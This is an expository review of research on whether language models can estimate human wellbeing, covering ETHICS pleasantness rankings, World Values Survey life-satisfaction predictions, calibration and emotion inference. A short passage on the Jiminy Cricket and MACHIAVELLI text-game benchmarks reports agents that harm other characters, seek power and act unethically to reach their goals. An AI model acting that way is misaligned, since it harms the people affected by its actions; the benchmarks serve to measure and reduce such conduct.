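Models seem to learn much of this from ordinary text. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model that turns each text into a long list of numbers. They found the single direction along which the scenarios' lists varied most, and used the workers' rankings only to learn which end was pleasant and where to set the cutoff. This ordered 73.9 percent of the test pairs correctly, nearly as many as BERT-large after full training. Their best result, with 300 directions, was 81.8 percent. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset made the task somewhat easier, because its scenarios were chosen to differ in pleasantness, so pleasantness is likely to be a main source of variation among them.

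In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found that GPT-4 got 88 of 100 hard-test pairs right, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. GPT-4 also did a different task. It saw both scenarios and picked one, so the test produced no utility function. In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built a Japanese version of the dataset. GPT-4o chose correctly in 93.4 percent of pairs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 59.7 percent.

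Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give more mixed results. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them and reports a score of 0.87 out of 1 on the utilitarianism task in English, using a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found utilitarianism the hardest of four ETHICS categories. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 76 percent before further training, and 82 percent when an algorithm searched for the set of answers that was most coherent according to the model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of weighing consequences, but their prompt may be part of the cause. It asked which statement was more "useful" and then whether one was more "pleasant". In their own example, the choice is between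 a game that makes a little brother giggle and one that tires him out enough to nap, and the two words favor different answers.

Today's strongest models are much more capable than GPT-4 and GPT-4o and would probably do better. The quality of the labels is therefore now a bigger worry than whether a model can match them.

### Rankings of videos

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang et al., 2022) extended the method to short clips from Reddit and Instagram, shown without sound. For the first of its two datasets, Video Cognitive Empathy, workers watched 61,046 clips, chose the emotions each clip made them feel from a list of 27, and rated the strength of those emotions from 1 to 10. About 13 people rated each clip. These are real self-reports, but only of how it feels to watch a 14-second clip. The best model's top choice was among the viewers' three strongest emotions 68.9 percent of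 the time. Always answering "amusement" would have scored 35.7 percent.

For the second dataset, Video to Valence, workers compared pairs drawn from 26,670 of the same clips by valence, or how positive or negative a feeling is. Mazeika and colleagues asked them which clip they thought other workers would find more pleasant, and told them to go by their own view only if they were uncertain. The researchers also suggested that workers imagine being next to the person filming. They kept a pair only if at least eight of nine workers agreed.

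They trained video models with the same kind of loss as in ETHICS. The best model ordered 86.7 percent of pairs correctly, but it ordered full lists of three or four clips correctly only 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. That model had already learned to recognise human actions in other videos. Without that earlier training, it ordered 63.4 percent of pairs correctly.

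Because the two datasets share clips, guesses about other people's pleasure can be compared with what viewers said they felt. A simple formula based on all 27 emotions predicted 89.6 percent of the rankings, while joy alone did no better than chance. The guesses were therefore broadly right, but the conditions were more favourable than when someone has to guess how a stranger's bereavement feels. The people guessing and the people reporting came from the same pool of mostly American workers and had watched the same clips. The researchers had also picked many of the pairs because viewers' emotions differed strongly between the two clips.

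### What the labels are

The ETHICS labels are secondhand predicted utility, meaning an onlooker's forecast of how an event would feel to a typical American. If workers overestimate how long grief lasts, as newly widowed Germans did, their mistake is recorded as the correct answer, and a model that avoids it scores lower. Even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with onlookers, whose judgments can differ from what people report about themselves.

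Discarding disputed pairs makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases where advice would be most useful. For example, some workers would prefer the higher salary and others the free evenings that come with a shorter drive, so the woman's choice between them might be discarded. If it were kept, the label would record what most workers think a typical American would enjoy, regardless of her own hours and friendships.

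The Japanese data suggest that this kind of disagreement is common. Takeshita and Rzepka measured workers' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.18 for utilitarianism, the lowest of any category, and 0.74 for everyday morality. They think this is because workers applied their own ideas of wellbeing. GPT-4o's score of 93.4 percent excludes pairs with split votes.

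### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose people rank a sweet apple above a sour one, and a sour one above the detergent. The scores 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do 3, 2.9 and 1. Both sets would have the same accuracy, but the gaps between their scores differ. Swapping the detergent for a sour apple is as big a gain as swapping a sour apple for a sweet one under the first set, but 19 times as big under the second.

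This matters when outcomes are uncertain, as in a choice between a sour apple for sure and a coin toss between the sweet apple and the detergent. The coin toss has an average score of 2 under both sets of scores. That makes it as good as the sour apple under the first set but clearly worse under the second. Most real advice involves such risks, and an assistant that has only a ranking cannot tell which are worth taking.

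Hendrycks and colleagues write that utilities are fixed up to a positive affine transformation, which means that the scores can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that result for people's choices between gambles. The ETHICS workers ranked events without any gambles, and their rankings are consistent with any scores that put the events in the same order.

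The training formula produces definite gaps between scores, but they needn't match differences in welfare. Suppose a model learned from individual votes, and 99 percent of people preferred finding $101 to finding $100. The best-fitting gap would be log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. If 80 percent preferred living near their friends to earning a higher salary, the gap would be only 1.4, although that choice matters far more to their welfare. ETHICS keeps only the agreed order, so its gaps don't reliably reflect the share of votes. They also depend on how long training lasts and how easily the model can tell the scenarios apart.

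Rankings also don't determine how one person's wellbeing compares with another's. If someone ranks the events of Marta's life separately from those of Yusuf's, we can add 10 to all of Marta's scores without changing either ranking, and she will seem much better off than he is. The ETHICS model puts everyone's events on one scale by treating everyone as the same typical American. Unless the scenario mentions the person's wealth, the model gives losing $100 the same score for a rich person as for a poor one.

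For some purposes, knowing the order of the options is enough. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) scored actions by how well they fitted a character's values, such as security or tradition, in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*. They used the scores to reorder an agent's three best options in a fantasy text game. This raised the share of actions the agent predicted correctly in unfamiliar settings from 55.4 to 57.5 percent.

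### Steering and grading agents in text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested whether a learned score could stop an agent from doing harm. Their Jiminy Cricket environment has 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which a player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Students spent six months going through the games' source code and marking which actions were good or bad, for whom, and to what degree on a scale from 1 to 3.

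The agent learns to estimate how many points each possible action will lead to, called the action's Q-value, and tends to choose actions with high Q-values. To steer it, the researchers gave a description of each action to a second model. If that model's score crossed a fixed threshold, they subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value, which in effect banned the action. Their main method used a model trained on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS to judge whether an action is wrong. In a separate experiment, they replaced it with a model trained on the pleasantness rankings and banned actions that scored below −1.92.

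| How the agent was steered | Harm to others per game | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Wrongness model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Pleasantness model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| The students' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The harm column adds up the severity of the agent's bad actions. The wrongness model reduced this total by 39 percent and the pleasantness model by 22 percent. For the most serious acts, such as killing, the pleasantness model did better, with a total of 0.040 compared with 0.054. But it was poor at recognising harm overall. Given a harmful and a harmless action, it would rate the harmful one as worse only 59 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the wrongness model.

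One likely reason is that the pleasantness model had learned to predict how an event feels to the person in the scenario, and stealing a painting may be pleasant for the thief. An objective meant to protect other people requires estimates of how the action affects them, but a short description of the action often leaves those effects out.

Steering barely reduced the agents' progress, but they were completing less than 4 percent of each game. Expert walkthroughs of the complete games had an average harm score of 14.12, and 17.2 percent of their point-earning actions were immoral. A more capable agent would therefore often have to choose between earning points and behaving well.

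Pan and colleagues found such a conflict in MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark in which agents play text-based stories by choosing actions from a menu. The benchmark scores the agent using labels that language models gave to the scenes. One measure is disutility, which *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) defines as the extent to which an agent's actions reduce other characters' wellbeing. Disutility avoids the problem with the thief because it counts the effects on everyone else. Other measures cover power-seeking and breaches of moral rules.

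According to the summary in *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue their goals, with no ethical restraint, achieved the most and behaved unethically most often. Agents based on GPT-4 faced a sharp trade-off between reaching their goals and behaving well. The benchmark can therefore show when protecting others makes an agent less successful, a conflict that the weaker Jiminy Cricket agents rarely encountered. Its wellbeing labels are still a language model's estimates, and because the characters are fictional, nobody can check them against the characters' own reports.

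## Predicting life satisfaction from survey profiles

The ETHICS rankings recorded what onlookers thought of imagined events. Surveys allow a stricter test, in which researchers give a model facts that a real person told an interviewer, ask it to estimate that person's life satisfaction, and compare the estimate with the person's own answer. Two large studies have done this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions, including how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 1 to 10.

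### Four models and 64,000 people

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, drew 1,000 people at random from each of 64 countries. They turned each person's survey answers into a profile of up to 46 facts, covering family, work, income, health, religion, values and trust in institutions. A profile might describe a woman in Brazil aged 25 to 34 who has finished secondary school, works full-time, is in good health and rates her freedom to run her own life at 7 out of 10. They then asked the model, "Overall, how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays?", and told it to answer with one number.

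The four models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all far weaker than today's best. The researchers compared them with ordinary regression, which predicts satisfaction as a weighted sum of the facts in the profile, and with the lasso, a version of regression that drops the least useful facts. They fitted both formulas to data from 80 percent of the people and used the other 20 percent for the test.

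Both formulas had a mean absolute error of 1.37 points. The best language models, GPT and Llama, had an error of 1.57, and the worst, Gemma, had 1.80. People's answers had a standard deviation of 2.28, so guessing the average for everyone would have given an error of about 1.8 points if the answers were normally distributed. This rough comparison suggests that the profiles made GPT's and Llama's predictions somewhat more accurate than guessing the average, with little or no improvement for Gemma.

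Regression had a large advantage because it was fitted to the life satisfaction answers of about 51,000 people in the same survey, while the language models were given none of those answers. Some of the models' extra error was also easy to remove. The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that Gemma's estimates averaged 6.0 and people's answers 7.0, so adding a point to every estimate would probably have brought Gemma's error much closer to the others'. The prompt may have caused part of this gap because it used a scale from 0 to 10, while the survey's ran from 1 to 10. A 7 on the survey's scale corresponds to about 6.7 on the prompt's.

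The language models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and smallest for those who answered 6 to 8. Regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree. An adviser that fails to recognize when people are miserable would serve those who most need advice poorly, though some of this difference in errors would appear even in a perfectly calibrated forecast.

### Which facts the models misweighted

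To find the source of the errors, the researchers fitted the same regression to people's answers and to each model's estimates, then compared the weights. The models got most of the directions right. For example, they gave lower estimates for people who were unemployed or in poor health, but they exaggerated both effects. According to the preprint, every model except Claude also gave too much weight to education, which has little connection with life satisfaction once income, health and marital status are held constant. All four models gave too much weight to whether a person considers democracy important.

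The models gave too little weight to income and to perceived freedom. People who feel they have little control over their lives are much less satisfied, and the models' estimates only partly reflected this.

Some of these errors resemble human ones, such as the focusing illusion and healthy people's overestimates of how unhappy illness makes others. But the study compared the models with regressions, not with people guessing from the same profiles, so it cannot show whether people would make larger or smaller errors.

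The survey's weights also don't measure causes. Each person answered only once, so the weight on freedom may partly reflect satisfied people feeling freer, rather than freedom making people more satisfied.

### Flattened countries

The researchers also found that life satisfaction differs between countries even after adjusting for the facts in the profiles. Country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were well above the United States, while Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were at the bottom. The models' estimates put nearly every country within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. The models gave the three Latin American countries no advantage or a slight disadvantage, and put the three lowest countries only modestly below average.

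Satisfaction also rises more steeply with income in countries with a low score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, than in other countries. The models' predictions rose with income at almost the same rate in both groups, which was too slow for the low-scoring countries and too fast for the others.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training data, which come mostly from rich, English-speaking countries with widespread internet access. As evidence, they show that the part of the error linked to people's characteristics was larger in poorer countries and in those with fewer internet users. Those countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, so the correlation is at most weak evidence for their explanation.

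### Dinosaurs and unicorns

Their other explanation is that models rely on how similar things sound. Essays and speeches often connect education with a good life, so a model might link the two more strongly than people's answers justify. To test this, the researchers invented facts that no survey has covered. In one scenario, fabricated research papers reported that people who listen to unicorn voices are 0.3 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives, and that people who have a dinosaur companion are 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied. The models read these papers and then estimated satisfaction for profiles that mentioned one of these two facts or one of five others whose wording fell between them, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

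GPT's, Gemma's and Llama's estimates changed gradually from one end of the series to the other, although the papers had covered only the two ends. Swapping which end was good reversed the slope, and papers on unrelated invented topics produced none. Claude's estimates moved in the same direction, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers conclude that the models generalize from what they have read by verbal similarity, without understanding. The experiment supports the claim about similarity, but it is less clear that relying on similarity was a mistake here. Nobody knows how keeping a dragon affects life satisfaction, and a careful person who believed the papers might also guess that dragons are similar to dinosaurs. The experiment also does not show that generalizing this way caused the models to overrate education.

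### Telling a model what the research found

The researchers then tried to correct one of the errors. Claude had estimated that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as similar people in the United States, or more so. In a trial covering 14 countries, they added one sentence to the prompt, stating that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower average satisfaction than people in many other regions.

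The estimates for the four African countries fell significantly below those for the United States, and the errors there shrank substantially, though a gap remained. The sentence also changed the estimates for Latin America and other regions it didn't mention, and it seems to have altered how much weight Claude gave to facts such as income and health. If a country's average is known, subtracting the excess from that country's estimates would be a safer correction, because it cannot affect other countries' estimates.

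### Six newer models

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, returned to the same survey and tested six newer models on all 93,901 people, in 66 countries and territories, who had answered the questions on satisfaction and income. This time the prompt used the survey's own 1-to-10 scale. The models made most of their predictions without extended reasoning, which Powdthavee switched off for three of them.

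The survey asks people which of ten income groups in their country their household belongs to. People's average satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each higher income group. The models' estimates rose by 0.239 to 0.284 points, which is 10 to 31 percent too much.

This and the 2025 finding that models underrate income can both be true, because the 2025 weights held education, employment, health and the other facts constant, whereas the 2026 slopes did not. People with higher incomes also tend to be better educated and are less often unemployed. A model that overrates education and employment can therefore give rich people estimates that are too high overall, even if it gives too little weight to income itself.

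Powdthavee tested the effect of income alone by having Claude Sonnet 5 rate 2,000 of the profiles at each of the ten income positions, with everything else unchanged. The estimate rose by an average of 0.154 points per step. This suggests that about 59% of Claude's overall slope of 0.262 comes from the stated income and the rest from other facts that correlate with income. Real people's incomes can't be varied this way, so the experiment shows how much stated income affects Claude's estimates but not whether the effect is the right size.

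Suppose the woman with the job offer accepts it, and the higher salary moves her household one step up the ladder. Claude would raise its estimate of her life satisfaction by about 0.15 points. By Stutzer and Frey's estimate, the longer drive would lower her satisfaction by about 0.13 points, which nearly cancels the gain. Claude's estimate would omit this loss because the survey profile doesn't include commuting.

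Powdthavee was mainly interested in how much satisfaction varies within each income group. It varies most among the poorest people. In the lowest group, the standard deviation of people's answers was about 45 percent above the average for all ten groups, and in the seventh it was 15 percent below. The models' estimates varied far less overall, but when Powdthavee divided each model's figures by that model's own average, much the same pattern appeared. Claude's estimates varied 58 percent more than its average in the lowest group and 17 percent less in the seventh. Statistical tests still found significant differences from people's answers for all six models. In the highest group, for example, people's answers varied about as much as average, while Claude's estimates varied 22 percent more.

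The pattern appears even when models aren't told a person's income. When Powdthavee removed income from the 2,000 profiles, the decline in Claude's variation from poor to rich hardly changed, while the decline for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became somewhat flatter. Other facts in the profiles, such as going without food or medicine, probably carry much of the same information. Ordinary regression also reproduced the pattern about as well as the middling language models, so a model needs no special insight into inequality to produce it.

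The newer study therefore confirms that estimates vary too little and complicates the finding on income. It leaves most of the 2025 results untested for current models, which may have improved on any of them. It does not report the average error for individuals, the correlation between estimates and answers, or the differences between countries' average estimates. It also does not re-examine how much weight the models give to education, unemployment or freedom when estimating average satisfaction, and its profiles leave out self-rated health.

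### How much compression is correct

Powdthavee reports that the models' estimates were compressed by 24 to 60 percent. Some compression is appropriate, and the right amount depends on how closely the estimates correlate with people's reported life satisfaction.

Call a person's report Y and the estimate P, with standard deviations σ_Y and σ_P. If the estimates are calibrated, the average report among people with estimate P is P. The error Y − P is then unrelated to P, so the covariance of Y and P equals the variance of P. The correlation is therefore

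r = cov(Y, P) / (σ_Y σ_P) = σ_P² / (σ_Y σ_P) = σ_P / σ_Y,

and so σ_P = r σ_Y. A wider spread than this would exaggerate the differences between people.

The average spread of people's answers within income groups was 2.168. Dividing each model's spread by this figure gives the correlation at which that spread would be right:

| Model | Spread of estimates | Compression | Correlation at which the spread is right |
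|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.864 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.898 | 59% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.945 | 56% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.977 | 55% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.021 | 53% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.642 | 24% | 0.76 |

We can't tell from these figures which models are calibrated without the actual correlations, but other research gives an idea of how accurate predictions can be. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States to test how well life satisfaction can be predicted. With nearly every variable in each survey and the best of several algorithms, they explained about 30 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55. They estimate this is roughly half of what is predictable in principle,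 given how much people's answers change when researchers ask them the same question again.

Life satisfaction may be slightly easier to predict from World Values Survey profiles, because they include perceived freedom. If the errors of the 2025 regression were bell-shaped, its average error of 1.37 would imply a correlation of about 0.66. The predictions of a calibrated forecaster with a correlation between 0.55 and 0.66 would have a spread of 1.19 to 1.43 points.

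By this standard, Gemini's estimates are probably too spread out, although they look the most lifelike. Their spread would be right only if Gemini explained 57 percent of the variance in people's answers, nearly everything that Oparina and colleagues consider predictable. If its estimates correlate with those answers at 0.55, two people whose estimates differ by one point would differ by only 0.73 points on average in their answers. Some of the extra spread may be random, because Powdthavee collected one answer per profile and left each provider's randomness settings unchanged. Randomness widens the spread without adding information.

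Claude's spread of 0.898 would be right if its correlation were 0.41. If its correlation were 0.55, the estimates would be too close together, and a one-point difference between two of them would correspond to a 1.33-point difference in people's answers. In either case, most of the 59 percent compression would be appropriate. Most of the compression would also be appropriate for the four older models, whose spreads were 47 to 59 percent of people's.

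The formula also explains much of the error for the least satisfied. If the forecaster is calibrated and the relationship is roughly linear, people who report y get an average estimate of m + r²(y − m), where m is the overall average. If m is 7 and r is 0.55, people who rate their lives at 2 get an average estimate of 5.5. The error arises because their profiles don't distinguish them well from happier people, and only more information about them would really fix it. Moving the estimates further from the average would make them more accurate for some miserable people, but it would also make them far too low for many fairly content people.

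Powdthavee asked the model to answer "as that person would most likely answer it", but the most likely answer can differ from the average. Suppose that among people with a certain profile, 40 percent answer 5 and 20 percent each answer 4, 3 and 2. The correct reply to the prompt is 5, but the calibrated estimate is the average, 3.8. Across profiles, the most likely answers can vary less than the averages if most profiles have the same most likely answer. They can also vary more, if a tiny change in probability changes the most likely answer from 7 to 8. A model could therefore follow the instruction perfectly and still fail a test of calibration. Asking for the average, or for the probability of each of the ten answers, would be a fairer test.

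Compression also appears in other surveys. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared the spread of models' answers with that of people's in four datasets. The typical ratio of the models' spread to people's ranged from 0.49 to 0.99. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) show that models' answers can vary less than people's but still more than the information given to the models justifies. They gave 14 models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked the models to predict each employee's answers to 68 questions about work. The models' rounded answers typically varied 24 to 59 percent as much as people's. But their full forecasts differed between employees 2 to 25 times as much as predictions from a regression on the same facts. The regression's predictions differed little because the facts were very weak predictors of the employees' answers.

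Compression matters to a researcher who wants an artificial population that looks like a real one, because that population needs the full spread of life satisfaction, including the very unhappy. It matters less when estimating one person's welfare, where the goal is the best average given what is known about them.

### Whether a 7 means the same everywhere

All of these comparisons treat people's own answers as the truth. There are two common objections to this. First, the steps on the scale may be unequal, so that going from 4 to 5 is a bigger improvement than going from 8 to 9. Second, people or countries may use the scale differently, so that a Mexican's 8 and a Japanese person's 6 mean the same level of satisfaction.

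In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) make the best-known case about unequal steps between answers. They argue that stretching the scale can reverse almost any finding about average happiness without changing the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in one group answers 6, while half of another group answer 4 and half answer 9. The second group has the higher average, 6.5. But if an answer of 4 stood for a wellbeing of 1, while 6 and 9 stood for themselves, the second group's average would be 5, below the first group's 6.

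In reply, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. For many characteristics in the German panel, they found reversals impossible or implausible. In experiments by Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), reported in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, people's steps between points on the scale were only mildly unequal. They then re-ran the analyses of 72 published papers on wellbeing. Steps that were unequal to a plausible degree could reverse the direction of about 20 percent of the results, rising to about 60 percent if any degree of inequality between steps was allowed.

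The directions of the effects of unemployment and income were fairly robust, but their relative size was not. Under plausible assumptions, the income needed to make up for unemployment could vary tenfold. The survey's weights are therefore an unreliable standard for judging how a model trades one fact off against another. It is safer to conclude that models overrate education, which hardly matters in the survey, than that they misjudge how much unemployment matters compared with income.

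Unequal steps on the answer scale affect only how much welfare a model's error represents, not how far its estimate is from the person's answer. If someone answered 3 and the model estimated 6, the estimate is still three points too high.

Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside the separate problem of differences between countries by assuming that everyone uses the scale in the same way. *A Happy Probability* (2024) points out that the World Happiness Report relies on a similar assumption when it ranks countries, because 10 out of 10 has to mean the same to a Finn as to an American. If Mexicans just give more generous ratings, then a model that rates them no higher than similar Americans mispredicts their answers but could be right about their welfare. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the country differences are real because they recur across surveys, but a national habit of generous rating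 would also recur.

Differences in how people use the scale could explain at most part of the language models' error. Regression predicted the same answers with an error of 1.37 points, and random differences in scale use contribute to the error that both methods share. The language models' error was 0.20 to 0.43 points larger. Systematic differences in scale use could account for some of this gap, because regression learned from the survey how people with each kind of profile tend to answer, and the language models did not. But the gap also includes Gemma's estimates being a point too low on average, which has a simpler explanation.

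National habits of rating everything higher or lower also can't explain why the models gave too much weight to unemployment and ill health. The researchers subtracted each country's average before estimating those weights, which removes any habit that shifts everyone's answers in a country by the same amount. Such habits could matter most for the differences between countries, which the models flattened. But they are unlikely to explain all of the flattening, because Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe have troubles that a list of 46 personal facts doesn't include.

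The survey data can also be wrong. Powdthavee found that many Iraqis in the dataset had nearly identical values for income and life satisfaction, and he left Iraq out of his main comparison of countries.

Researchers could measure national differences in scale use by asking people in each country to rate the same few descriptions of people's lives. If Mexicans rated those lives higher than Americans did, the gap would show how much to adjust comparisons between the two countries. Having models rate the same descriptions would show whether their estimates follow one country's use of the scale.

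### How sure the models are

Someone using a welfare estimate also needs to know how far to trust it. If an assistant scores one job 7.1 and another 7.3, its advice should depend on whether its margin of error is 0.1 points or 2 points. In both World Values Survey studies, models were asked for a single number, and no published test seems to have checked models' stated uncertainty about life satisfaction against people's reports.

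Evidence from other subjects suggests that language models are overconfident, though much of it concerns older models. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and give a range with a 99 percent chance of containing the true value. On average, the ranges contained it 65 percent of the time. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning problems to five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent, compared with about 4 percent for people who answered similar questions.

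In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) gave eight models a task closer to judging wellbeing. The models scored texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness and emotion, and stated how likely each score was to fall close to the human rating. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 percentage points. GPT-5-mini ranked the texts best, yet its gap was 47 points, so a model that ranks texts well can still misjudge how accurate its scores are. Corrections learned from human ratings could shrink such gaps to about 3 points, but most did so by giving nearly every score the same confidence, which was accurate on average but useless for telling good estimates from bad ones.

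The Lithuanian study is the closest to a direct test, although its questions were about work, not life as a whole. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 14 models give a probability for every possible answer, then scored these forecasts by how much probability they placed on or near each employee's actual answer. The baseline gave everyone the same forecast, based on the answers of 163 other employees. If 30 percent of those employees had answered 4, the baseline gave each person a 30 percent chance of answering 4.

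All 14 models did worse than this baseline, by 6 to 55 percent, mainly because their average forecasts didn't match how Lithuanian employees answer. The 31 ordinary chat models tested did even worse, trailing the baseline by 41 to 104 percent. The researchers asked them the same questions up to 20 times per person and treated the spread of replies as a forecast, but the replies were much too similar to one another. Getting the same number each time is therefore no sign that the number is reliable.

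Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also blended each of the 14 models' forecasts with the baseline. The best blends gave the model a weight of only 5 to 25 percent, and no blend was clearly better than the baseline alone. A regression on the eleven facts beat the baseline by just 1 percent, so those profiles contained little information that any forecaster could use. The World Values Survey profiles are much more informative, so models might do better with them.

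## Judging emotions from situations and from people's own words

A survey profile covers only what an interviewer thought to ask. A model can also judge how someone feels from a description of their situation or from something they have written. Suppose the woman takes the distant job and writes to a friend after her first week. A researcher could compare a model's reading of the message with what other readers think she feels, or with what she says she feels. If the model predicted her feelings before she started, the researcher could compare the prediction with how she felt that week. Only this last comparison tests whether a model can predict feelings, which is what an adviser needs to do, but the most impressive published scores come from comparisons with readers.

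### Agreement with onlookers

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) presents a test based on appraisal theory, which holds that a person's emotion depends on both an event and how they evaluate it. In one story, Amy hopes to get into the local state college and believes she can influence the decision, but the college rejects her. Readers choose whether she feels joyful, grateful, frustrated or disappointed. In other questions they reason backwards, for example from her emotion and the result to which college she wanted. Variants of 20 such stories produced 1,280 questions, half of them with a picture of the character's face. In total, 567 people took part, and about 20 answered each question.

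People often disagreed with the answer that theory predicted, so the researchers counted the majority's answer as correct. They measured how often each person agreed with the majority of the others, and how often GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with it. These are some of the results for stories without pictures:

| What readers had to infer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion | 64% | 62% (Claude) |
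| What the character wanted | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Whether the character felt in control | 73% | 87% (Claude) |
| The outcome, in stories about danger and surprise | 76% | 90% (GPT-4) |
| Whether the character felt safe | 70% | 61% (Claude) |

Reasoning step by step before answering raised the models' agreement by about seven percentage points on average.

A model can beat people on this measure without understanding Amy any better than they do. If 64 percent of readers pick "disappointed", a model that always gives the most popular answer matches the majority every time, while the average reader matches the majority 64 percent of the time. Amy is also fictional, so nobody can check whether the majority was right. Standard tests of emotional intelligence have a similar limit, because they score answers against a fixed key. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional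 intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81 percent on five such tests, compared with 56 percent for people.

*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* tested whether GPT-4 could predict people's real emotional reactions. Researchers had 519 people rate their reactions to 354 videos and 300 pictures on 48 scales, and asked GPT-4 to rate the same material. Its ratings predicted people's with high accuracy, and also worked well in place of human ratings in a model of brain activity in 97 people. But GPT-4 had information only about what was in each video or picture, so it could predict only what viewers' reactions had in common.

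Models' ratings match people's less closely for some unpleasant emotions. *Emotionally Aligned?*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, compared models' ratings of the emotions in 11 short stories with those of 106 people. DeepSeek-R1's ratings accounted for 68 percent of the variation in people's ratings of seven basic emotions, such as joy and fear, but only 20 percent for anxiety, despair, irritation and rage. GPT-4o did better on these four, at 61 percent. But when it had to pick which of the four best fitted each story, its choices were unrelated to people's. Only four stories targeted these emotions, so the figures are rough.

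GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also overestimated how intense the four emotions were in every story. The percentages do not reflect this error because they come from a regression, which is not affected by a constant excess. The error would be serious in a welfare estimate, which has to show how bad an experience is as well as what kind it is.

These models are all much weaker than today's best, which would probably agree with onlookers at least as well.

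### How a model can match the average and miss the individual

Suppose a model knows exactly how people feel on average in every situation. Let σ_m be the standard deviation of these averages across situations, and σ_d the standard deviation of individuals' feelings around the average in any one situation. If a researcher compares the model's estimates with the average report of n people, the correlation is

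σ_m / √(σ_m² + σ_d²/n).

If individuals differ twice as much as situations do (σ_m = 1, σ_d = 2), the model's estimates correlate at 0.91 with the average of 20 people's reports and at 0.45 with one person's report. The first correlation is higher because averaging over 20 people removes most of the individual differences that the model cannot predict.

This matters for the woman with the job offer because some people find an hour alone in the car restful and others dread it. A model that can predict only the average reaction would give them all the same advice.

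The calculation also assumes that the average comes from people in the situation. An average of onlookers' guesses can be wrong for nearly everyone in it, as it was when healthy people guessed the mood of dialysis patients.

### Agreement with the person

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and language models identify the emotions in someone's writing. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who chose the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then guessed the writers' choices. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a guesser finds most of the writer's emotions and adds few others. The models scored 0.40, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the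 writer scored 0.32, and other readers scored 0.28.

The models did better because they found an average of 50 percent of the authors' emotions, while the demographically similar readers found 29 percent. When either group named an emotion, it was right only about 38 percent of the time. Part of the models' advantage probably comes from how the researchers combined answers. They counted an emotion only if most of a group had chosen it, which discards emotions that the group disagrees about, and people generally disagreed more than the models did. When counted individually, the similar readers found 39 percent. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race hardly helped.

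Often the text did not show which emotions its author had reported. One author introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others labelled emotional-sounding posts "neutral". The authors' labels are imperfect too, because Li and colleagues asked them which emotions each post expressed, sometimes months after they had written it.

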